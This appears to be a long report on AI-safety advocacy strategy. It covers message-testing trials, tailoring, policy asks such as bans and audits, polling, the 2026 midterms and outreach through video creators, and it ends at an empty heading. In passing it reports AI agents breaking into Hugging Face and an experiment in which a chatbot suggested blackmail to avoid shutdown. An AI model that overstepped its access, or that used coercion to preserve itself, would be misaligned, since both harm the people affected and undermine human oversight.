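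A group can test a message on fewer people by asking about the policy both before and after people see the message. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, the group needs only about half as many people. But asking beforehand may hide the message's effect, because people may try to keep their answers consistent.

A group can also test messages outside a survey. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Facebook advertisements with Extinction Rebellion UK, which reached over 350,000 users in three British cities. The trial compared an urgent instruction with a polite invitation to local climate events, and also varied the images. This is more realistic than a survey because people are free to ignore the advertisements. But a group that copies it should randomise who sees each version. Advertising software normally looks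 for the people most likely to click, so it could send the two versions to different kinds of people.

### What recent randomised tests have found

The most relevant trial is a proposal from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. In November or December 2025, Nadel (2025), in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, sought funding on the crowdfunding site Manifund to test which AI harms move people to act. The trial was to cost $13,175 and split about 1,600 participants across eight conditions. With about 200 people per condition, it could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Two weeks before the deadline, the proposal had raised nothing.

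The lab went ahead with a bigger, preregistered trial in March 2026, so at least some of the money probably came from elsewhere. The trial tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the arguments' scores on an index of willingness to act.

| Argument | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
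| Human extinction | 14 |

These scores are relative to the best argument, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. If the environmental text raised willingness by 7 points and zero on the index stood for no effect, the extinction text would have raised it by about 1 point. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but without the figures for each argument, we can't tell which text persuaded them. If each person read one argument, then about 315 people read each, and the difference between two petition rates would have a margin of error of about ±7 points. The trial could distinguish the arguments at the top of the list from those at the bottom, but not arguments ranked next to each other.

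Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, which describes the lab's trial, says that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. But people weren't randomly assigned to feel angry, so those already inclined to act may have been angrier. The article also urges funders to support campaigns against data centres, and says that the Climate Emergency Fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. According to Nadel, that fund is one of the lab's donors. Preregistration limits how much a donor's interest could influence the results, but other researchers should repeat the trial before anyone builds a national campaign on it.

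Extinction came last in both the British trial and the American MaxDiff test, which is the best evidence against leading with it in public. The results are less consistent about what to say instead. The MaxDiff test didn't include environmental harm among its six themes, and the British trial had no argument about children and AI companions, so each test left out a theme that did, or might have done, very well in the other. British and American campaigns might also need different messages.

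Both tests took place before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If extinction messages fail because people can't think of an example, the break-in should have made those messages more convincing. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the market research firm Engagious, describes focus groups held in late July with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

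In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to the firm, future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals. The new script covered current problems such as jobs and harm to children first, then the incident, then catastrophe.

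This wasn't a randomised test. Different people heard the two scripts weeks apart, and the firm made other changes that could also have helped. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. Still, the finding is important enough to test properly, by randomly giving people the same text about catastrophe with or without the incident. If the incident makes a large difference, the rankings from 2025 and early 2026 are out of date.

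Trials on other causes suggest how large an effect to expect on behaviour. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) compared five texts with an unrelated text in a trial of about 3,500 UK adults. All five improved attitudes, so a group that measured only attitudes would have judged them all successful. Three made people more willing to act, but only one changed what people did. That text gave examples of protests that had worked, and it raised by 2 percentage points the share of people who clicked through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP.

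A gain of 2 percentage points is worthwhile, because if a campaign sent that text to 100,000 similar people and got the same effect, 2,000 more of them would click. But detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 people per group, and the protest trial had only about 580 per group if it divided them equally. When a small trial does find a small effect, its estimate is often too large because of chance.

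*The Effects Of Digital Advocacy* (Polanco, 2026) had less encouraging results. People who saw animal advocacy videos and articles responded emotionally but didn't change their behaviour, and some of the material backfired with audiences who are usually allies. An AI safety group should therefore test its messages on existing supporters too.

Researchers are starting to run trials large enough to compare many messages. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to increase public, political and financial advocacy on climate change. It compared 17 approaches on 31,324 US residents, more than 1,700 for each, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). On AI, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment on attitudes to AI and jobs with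 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy, and recorded whether they signed petitions on Change.org. Few advocacy groups could afford a sample this large alone, but several could share the cost.

### Does tailoring pay?

Tailoring means giving different segments different messages. It can help only if different segments respond best to different messages. Suppose a jobs message raises support by 6 points in one segment and 2 in another, and every alternative does worse in both. The group should then send the jobs message to everyone, even though its effect differs between the segments.

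Suppose instead that the best message depends on the segment, and that the two segments are the same size. The table shows the rise in support, in percentage points.

| | Segment A | Segment B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone gets the jobs message | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone gets the loss-of-control message | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Each segment gets its best message | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

Tailoring gains 1.5 points if the group knows everybody's segment. If it puts one person in five in the wrong segment, the average falls to 4.9 points, which is still above the general message's 4. But the group has to ask people questions to sort them. Among 10,000 visitors to its website, the general message would win over 400 people, and the tailored ones would win over 490 if everyone answered the questions. If half of the visitors closed the page on seeing the questions, the tailored messages would win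 over only 245.

It matters a lot, then, how often the best message differs between segments. Alexander Coppock, a political scientist, argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that it differs less often than campaigners think. Across many experiments on US policy issues, he found that different groups, including Republicans and Democrats, moved in the same direction and by similar amounts when they received the same information. The groups remained far apart because they had started that way. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports a similar result from 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. The average advertisement changed people's vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, and the effect varied little with the message or the viewer.

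The best evidence for tailoring comes from *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023). They tested a set of policy advertisements, then used machine learning to predict which would work best on each person. When all the advertisements promoted the same policy, targeting them this way beat the alternative strategies, including sending everyone the single best advertisement, by an average of 70% or more. If the single best advertisement moved support by 3 points, a 70% larger effect would be about 5 points.

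That is a large gain, but it appeared mainly for one of the two policies the researchers studied. Choosing messages by more than one personal characteristic brought no further benefit, so a campaign that already knows one relevant fact about people, such as whether they have children, might get most of the benefit without a long questionnaire. In a second study, the researchers used the method to choose which policy to discuss with each person, and the advantage was smaller.

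Studies of AI-written messages have mostly found even less benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote political messages for 8,587 people. Messages tailored to the reader's characteristics moved opinion by 4.8 points and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be chance. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), chatbots discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Personalising the conversation increased the shift in opinion by less than 1 point on average.

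Salvi and colleagues (2025) reported a much bigger number in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In online debates involving 900 people, a GPT-4 that was given its opponent's age, politics and other details had 81% higher odds of increasing the opponent's agreement than a human debater. But because this compares a personalised AI with a human, it doesn't isolate the effect of personalising. The result also may not apply to leaflets, because in a debate each side can answer the other.

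The few results on AI risk fit this pattern. In the MaxDiff test, messages about jobs and children did well with most groups, although some age groups had other favourites. In Diffusion's test, Pragmatic Sceptics and Alarmed Populists, two of the UK's most worried mindsets, responded most strongly to the same kind of message. When Engagious found that warnings from company leaders worked on liberals but not on conservatives, it didn't write a separate script for conservatives but found a better example that worked on both.

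One good message will usually beat several tailored ones if it does best, or nearly best, in every large segment, if the group can't cheaply tell who belongs to which segment, or if the group can't afford to test the messages in each segment. Most advocacy groups won't be able to afford that testing. The 12,500 people needed to detect a 5-point difference between two segments would be enough to compare seven messages with a control text, at 1,560 people each. Unless the group has good reason to expect its segments to respond differently, it is more likely to find an effective message by testing seven messages than by testing one message in two segments.

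Tailoring is more promising when the group already knows the audience and the difference is obvious. For example, a senator's aide and a worried parent need different letters, and the group can tell them apart without latent class analysis. For the general public, the group could use MaxDiff to cut 20 messages to four or five, then test those in a randomised trial. It should keep at least one message about extinction on the shortlist even if it ranks low, because the ranking can't show whether the message would motivate the few people most likely to volunteer.

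## Choosing what to ask governments for

Advocates who worry about AI ask governments for everything from age checks on chatbots to a worldwide halt to developing the most powerful systems. A campaign needs to choose which policy to ask for as carefully as it chooses its message, because a popular policy may do little about existential risk, and one that would do a lot may have almost no chance of becoming law.

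### The main asks

| Ask | What it would require | Who campaigns for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause or treaty | Governments halt work on more powerful systems and agree who decides when it can resume | PauseAI |
| Ban on superintelligence | A law against building AI that surpasses people at most tasks | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI |
| Testing and audits | Developers let independent experts examine their most powerful models | AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute |
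| Liability | Developers pay for harm their systems cause | PauseAI's UK branch |
| Protection of children | Age checks and safety rules for chatbots | Encode, bereaved parents |
| Protection of jobs | Notice of layoffs caused by AI, or a public share in AI companies' profits | Trade unions, Senator Bernie Sanders |

PauseAI wants an international agency to decide when developers can safely build more powerful systems, and would let any large enough group of countries veto the release of a superhuman AI. It thinks governments could enforce this because so few companies supply AI chips. But the US would have to agree. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. PauseAI's UK branch also campaigns for a liability bill, which it considers the most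 useful law the UK could realistically pass soon.

Sanders announced his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and presented it in detail with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would be permanent, and work on other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to exist. The US would have to pursue international agreements against superintelligence. According to Scripps News, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI, and the bill would forbid what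 Casar called "AI building AI".

The summary's definition of superintelligence includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, may be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A court might therefore decide that the ban covers a product already in use, although Casar told reporters that nobody was coming to take away people's ChatGPT. Advocates who ask people to support the bill should expect questions about this.

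The main audit proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The AI Kill Switch Act, also bipartisan, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models.

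"Independent audits" is too vague as a policy request, because the companies can point to the external auditors in their voluntary accord with Trump, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes. A campaign would have to specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and what happens if a model fails.

A group may also have to defend laws that already exist. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that someone would have to decide whether a state law was stronger.

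### Support by party and segment

Polls show that the parties differ much more on some policies than on others. The table includes a question from Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) about whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slow development.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create a federal agency to oversee AI (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) | 85% | 79% | 6 points |
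| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup, 2025) | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
| Regulate AI strictly (Eichen and colleagues, 2025) | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
| Oppose data centres in their community (Talking Points Memo, 2026) | 76% | 52% | 24 points |

Opposition to data centres has the largest party gap, though advocates often describe it as an issue that unites left and right. A narrow majority of Republicans still oppose data centres. On Politico's question about a pause, voters on the left and right were 14 points apart.

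Support for a ban is harder to judge. In a 2025 poll published by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of US adults said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. That figure combines support for a testing requirement with support for a permanent ban, so Sanders can't count all of them as supporters of his bill.

Published segmentations mostly measure support for regulation in general, so an advocacy group should have people in its own segments choose between at least two specific policies, such as audits and a ban.

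### Why support shrinks

More than 80% of Americans tell pollsters they support background checks for private gun sales. When the policy was on the ballot in 2016, it got about 50% of the vote in Nevada and 48% in Maine. Neither state is typical of the country, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people backed the idea more readily than a particular law that opponents were campaigning against.

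Short poll questions leave out opponents' arguments that AI regulation would let China overtake the US and would cost money by slowing adoption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Voters may hear this figure even though, as Broadband Breakfast points out, it rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

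The Program for Public Consultation shows people arguments for and against a policy before asking what they think, which makes its results more useful than most. But its respondents don't have to give up anything to support a new agency. CBS News found that in the midterms, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still largely voted for Republican candidates, presumably because other issues mattered more to them.

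Support doesn't always shrink, as the data centre ballot measures show. Residents expect noise and higher electricity bills, while many of the benefits go elsewhere. A pause on AI development would affect people differently because those who use AI at work might think they were losing something.

### Measuring trade-offs with a conjoint experiment

In a conjoint experiment, each respondent sees two packages of policies side by side, picks one, and repeats this with several new pairs. The survey software sets every feature of each package at random.

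Suppose each package contains a rule for powerful AI models, a cost to households and a condition about China. The numbers below are invented.

| Feature | How often people chose packages containing it | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new rule | 40% | Baseline |
| Independent audits | 58% | +18 points |
| Pause | 52% | +12 points |
| | | |
| No cost | 55% | Baseline |
| $20 a month in higher prices | 45% | −10 points |
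| | | |
| US acts alone | 47% | Baseline |
| US acts only if China does | 53% | +6 points |

The last column gives the average marginal component effect (AMCE), a measure introduced by Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*:

AMCE = P(chosen, with the feature) − P(chosen, with the baseline)

Both probabilities are averages over all the other features. Here a $20 monthly cost would cancel most of the appeal of a pause but only a little over half the appeal of audits. The group should also check whether the China condition matters more when the package contains a pause. If it does, adding the effects would give the wrong answer.

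If 1,200 respondents each compared six pairs, they would judge 14,400 packages, including 4,800 with each of the three rules. The margin of error for the difference between two rules would be about ±2 points, or somewhat more because each person makes several choices. In a segment with 10% of the respondents, it would be at least ±6 points.

A positive AMCE doesn't mean that most people support a policy. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) explain why in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* Suppose packages differ only in whether they include a pause and whether they cost a lot. Forty per cent of people always choose the package with a pause. The other 60% choose the cheaper package, and if the costs are equal, they choose the one without a pause. The pause raises the chance of selection by 50 points in the first group and lowers it by 25 in the second,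 so its AMCE is

0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 25 = +5 points

But in a referendum on the pause alone, 60% would vote against it. The calculation gives more weight to people who care strongly, which is useful if the group wants volunteers but misleading if it needs a majority.

In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Bechtel and Scheve ran conjoint experiments in France, Germany, the UK and the US. People were less likely to support expensive climate agreements and more likely to support those that included more countries. Support for an AI treaty might well follow the same pattern, so a survey question about "a treaty" that doesn't name the participants would miss much of what people care about.

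### Do campaigns on everyday harms reduce catastrophic risk?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that a campaign about everyday harms can raise the salience of AI and create demand for "structural measures" against its larger risks. For this to work, four things have to happen:

1. Worry about a proximate harm makes AI rank higher among people's concerns.
2. Those people put pressure on legislators.
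3. Legislators pass rules on testing or liability instead of dealing only with the original harm.
4. Regulators or courts use those rules against catastrophic risks too.

If the first step had a 70% chance of happening, and each later step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be 24%.

Some evidence supports the first step. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about suicides linked to chatbots appeared in August 2025. For the second step, the paper cites successful campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns. But those campaigns sought laws on the subject that worried their supporters, so they are poor evidence for the third step.

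A campaign about children could easily stop at age limits or warnings. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, after parents had spoken publicly about their children's deaths. The law requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, to tell children that they are talking to a machine, and to remind them every three hours to take a break. Families can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't require anyone to test whether a model could help build a weapon or evade human control.

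Other everyday concerns have led to similarly narrow proposals. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed requiring companies to report layoffs caused by AI, which would improve data about jobs but not make models safer. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill that would protect households from the energy costs of data centres. In November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it.

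Colorado's 2024 AI law aimed to prevent discrimination by automated systems and included testing requirements. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The state laws that deal most directly with catastrophic risk came from legislators who set out to address it, rather than from bills about children or jobs. California's SB 53, by Scott Wiener, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, by Alex Bores, has similar aims.

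The 2025 fight over a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws offers better evidence for spillover. Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise for a shorter moratorium because she feared it would weaken protections for children and artists. The Senate then dropped the moratorium, which left California free to pass SB 53. Concern about everyday harms therefore helped protect a law about catastrophic ones, though it hadn't produced that law.

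Liability also extends to other harms more easily than age limits do. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, to pursue product liability claims over her son's use of a chatbot. In September, shortly after Garcia and other parents testified to the Senate, Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would allow product liability claims against developers of AI systems in general, so somebody harmed by a cyberattack might be able to use it too. But it wouldn't help after human extinction, and developers may not expect to pay the full damages from a disaster that would bankrupt them first.

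An advocacy group can test part of the claim by randomly choosing half of its mailing list to receive a campaign about children and chatbots, and sending the other half nothing. A month later, it could send everyone a draft letter demanding audits of powerful models. If 3% of the first half sent the letter and 2% of the second half did, the children's campaign would have increased support for audits. Detecting that difference would take about 3,800 people in each half. The campaign could also reduce support, because people who have already written one letter about AI may think they have done enough. The experiment wouldn't show how legislators would respond, so the group should also ask their staff whether a child safety bill makes a vote on audits more or less likely.

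### Coalitions

PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together in London in February 2026, past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross. PauseAI says the two groups supplied about equal numbers of the roughly 300 marchers. It also says the march succeeded in uniting people who worry about AI's existing harms with people who worry about extinction, two camps that have often been hostile to each other.

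If PauseAI's estimate is right, about 150 people came through PauseAI itself. Its largest UK protest a year earlier had drawn fewer than 50, so the coalition wasn't the only reason for the growth. The two groups could march behind separate banners, but a joint letter to an MP would have to ask for a global pause, citizens' assemblies or both.

Alex McCoy of Humans First argues in Transformer that the people AI already harms will fight hardest, and that AI safety advocates can't match the industry's money without them as allies. Leicht replies that if advocates took up an "omnicause" covering everybody's complaints, the safety demand would be gone by the time a legislature wrote the law. PauseAI guards against this with its name, which makes its main demand hard to drop.

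The case of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supports both sides. In 2024 the union backed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, giving the bill support from outside the AI safety field without making it about actors. But that September, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed two other bills that the union wanted, which protect performers from unauthorised digital copies.

Religious and conservative groups have also supported limits on the most powerful AI. In May 2025 two prominent evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump to warn against building smarter-than-human machines that nobody could control. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. Its signatories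 included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Sanders also attended a conference on AI with Bannon and other Republicans the week before he presented his bill.

But signing a statement is easier than sponsoring a bill together. Sanders and Casar are both leading progressives, so their bill could make a ban on superintelligence look partisan even if Republican voters like the idea. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both have sponsors from each party. A campaign that needs Republican votes should look for a Republican sponsor before it asks the public to support a bill.

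### What the 2026 midterms showed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, after many of their candidates had campaigned against data centres or technology companies. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

Other issues mattered more to voters than AI. Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies, poll shows* (2026) describes a survey of about 100,000 voters in which 9 in 10 said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor. About a quarter called AI crucial. More than half called government corruption crucial, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), which covers the same survey. Consumer prices had risen 3.7%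 in a year, and about two-thirds of voters thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse. Republicans would probably have done badly even without a dispute over AI.

The best evidence that Republicans lose votes over data centres comes from a survey in Talking Points Memo. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Some of this gap exists because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, but opponents were still more likely to favour the Democrat after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. Even so, some people may have chosen the Democrat first and then adopted that candidate's view of data centres.

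Two Texas Republicans, Governor Greg Abbott and Attorney General Ken Paxton, turned against data centres as the backlash grew, and both lost. Voters may not have believed them, or other issues may have decided the races. The local ballot measures are much better evidence of what voters wanted, but only about data centres, not the AI models that run in them.

Groups that spent money to influence AI policy had mixed results. In the June primary for a New York House seat, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, the author of the RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Groups linked to Leading the Future later spent an estimated $4.1 million (NDTV Profit) to $4.8 million (Miller and colleagues) on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

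In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) looked at twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The cryptocurrency and AI industries had backed the losing side in nine of them. Across all twelve, their political committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These results don't show that the money repelled voters, because they combine two industries and most of the candidates those industries backed were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans.

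The spending did cause problems for the donors. After Bores lost, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. The group also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

The new Democratic majorities can't pass a federal law alone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts 56 Democrats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most laws require. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House. State laws may be easier to pass, since Democrats won full control of six more states.

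### Choosing among three asks

Suppose an advocacy group that wants to reduce catastrophic risk can send a draft letter to 10,000 people in its target segment. It is choosing whether to ask for rules that protect children from chatbots, mandatory audits of powerful models or a ban on superintelligence. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| | Child protection | Audits | Ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
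| Support in the segment | 85% | 80% | 55% |
| Supporters who send the letter | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Letters sent | 340 | 160 | 165 |
| Added chance of adoption per 100 letters | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Total added chance of adoption | 3.4 points | 0.8 points | 0.165 points |
| Share of catastrophic risk removed if adopted | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Expected reduction, in millionths of the risk | 340 | 800 | 660 |

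The last row multiplies the two rows above it. For audits, an extra 0.8% chance of removing 10% of the risk gives an expected reduction of 0.08%, or 800 millionths. Audits score highest, although they have neither the most support nor the largest effect on risk. The table uses the added chance of adoption because the group gets no credit for a law that would have passed without its letters.

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most.

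| Change | Child protection | Audits | Ban | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 340 | 800 | 660 | Audits |
| Support for a ban is 65%, not 55% | 340 | 800 | 780 | Audits |
| 4% of the ban's supporters write, not 3% | 340 | 800 | 880 | Ban |
| Child protection removes 3% of the risk, not 1% | 1,020 | 800 | 660 | Child protection |

One more letter from every hundred supporters would change the group's choice, but a 10-point error in support for the ban would not. Polls usually measure support and not how many letters supporters send, so the group should run a test that counts real letters before it pays for a more precise poll.

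The last line of the table expresses the spillover claim as a number. Child protection ranks first if it leads to testing or liability rules that cover more than chatbots for children, and last if it leads only to age limits. A survey of the public can't supply that number, and experts disagree about how much risk any of these laws would remove. The group could ask several experts for a range and check whether audits still rank first at both ends. If they don't, the group could add a general duty to test models to its child protection bill, then ask legislators' staff whether the addition would lose the bill votes.

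## Reaching worried people and getting them to act

Once an advocacy group has a message and a policy ask, it has to reach people who are likely to act. Age, sex and party barely predict who belongs to which segment, so the group can't just buy a list of those people. It has to go where they already gather or give them a reason to come forward.

### Finding a segment without demographics

One cheap way to reach the segment is to publish something that appeals mainly to it. Anyone who watches a 40-minute video about AI agents breaking into computer systems has shown an interest that a list of ages and addresses would not reveal. The subject affects who watches. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes Janet Oganah, who makes TikTok videos about AI, mostly about work and jobs. About 70% of her audience are women, and she says they might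 not otherwise hear from people who work on AI safety.

Changing a video's title can change its audience. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it got 10 million views. Some of the new viewers may have been looking for a crime story, so a group that copied him would still need to find out who its viewers were.

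If a segmentation includes people's news habits, a group can use them to choose channels. Seismic's World Guardians, for example, prefer traditional television news, so a campaign aimed at them should probably brief television reporters before it pays for podcasts. To compare two channels, a group can divide the cost of reaching one person by the share of the audience that belongs to the segment. If a television advertisement costs 2 cents per viewer and 10% of viewers are in the segment, reaching each member costs 20 cents. A podcast that costs 5 cents per listener is cheaper per member, at 12.5 cents, if 40% of its listeners are in the segment. The group can estimate these shares by giving its short questionnaire to about 200 people from each audience.

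Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, explains that organisers can work through existing associations, such as churches, unions and parties, or build a network of their own. Working through an association is often faster because it already has sympathetic members and a way to contact them. But the association may use the campaign for its own purposes, or its leaders may pull out and make it harder for members to take part. A new network takes more work but is more reliable once it exists. Organisers also tend to recruit people they know, so an AI safety group made up mostly of young male graduates will attract more of them unless it deliberately looks elsewhere.

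Whichever channel people come through, the group should ask them two or three questions when they sign up, such as which harm worries them most and whether they have ever contacted a legislator. It should put the questions after the sign-up button, so people who skip them still join.

### Choosing who speaks

ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a science channel run by the author Hank Green, which got 1.8 million. These creators already had large audiences, so their higher view counts don't show that they argue better than ControlAI's staff. Judging which was the better use of money would require the price of each sponsorship.

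Other organisations have done the same. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects that make AI safety content, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their content during that time was about AI's effects on society.

Paying a creator doesn't make them agree with the sponsor. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing view seriously. His viewers may trust him partly because he says things like this. But a group that wants to warn people about extinction may end up paying for a milder video about how quickly AI is improving.

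There is limited evidence that trust in the speaker affects how people respond to messages about AI. In the Engagious focus groups, warnings from the heads of AI companies worked better on liberals than on conservatives. A later script worked on both groups, but it changed the content as well as the speaker, so the improvement may not have come from the change of speaker.

Older research on other subjects separates the effect of the messenger from that of the message. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed an article on atomic submarines, for instance, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. An AI safety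 group could run a similar test by having a scientist, a pastor and a popular creator read the same script to randomly chosen audiences. It should survey the audiences again a month later before paying extra for the most persuasive messenger.

Speakers have to use words their audience knows. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs the research group Palisade, practised by telling strangers in bars and airports that he thinks we might all die. He found that they wanted to hear more, which is a good sign but doesn't mean they believed him. He warns other advocates that terms like "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to people outside the field.

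### What a view is worth

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch tried to compare channels by what they achieved per dollar. They multiplied a video's views by its length and the share of it that people watched to get total minutes viewed. They then multiplied this by three scores, for audience quality, message accuracy and how closely the message matched what AI safety advocates want to say. They divided the result by the money spent to get quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

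Unlike the minutes, which are data, the scores are opinions. To help rate the creators, Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name their favourites, which probably helped creators popular with people already committed to the cause. The costs can be uncertain too. One commenter calculated that a prize-winning short film had earned 228 minutes per dollar, but only by treating its $20,000 prize as the full production cost.

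Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* cites an average of about 120 minutes per dollar to promote a paid fellowship. Chen's organisation, Manifund, funds AI safety videos and was considering a fellowship at Mox, so the people publishing these estimates had some reason to want them to be high.

Suppose 1.6 million people watch a video for an average of five minutes each. At 120 minutes per dollar, those 8 million minutes would cost about $67,000. At that same cost per minute, each letter to a legislator would cost about $42 if one viewer in 1,000 then writes one, or about $417 if one in 10,000 does.

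A view count also doesn't show whether the viewers were already worried, whether they changed their minds or whether they live where the decision will be made. Format may matter too. A commenter on the YouTube study argued that makers of very short videos rarely get their followers to join anything, while podcasters and makers of long videos can. A group can check this cheaply by giving each creator a different sign-up link and counting the people who use it and later act.

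### From sympathy to action

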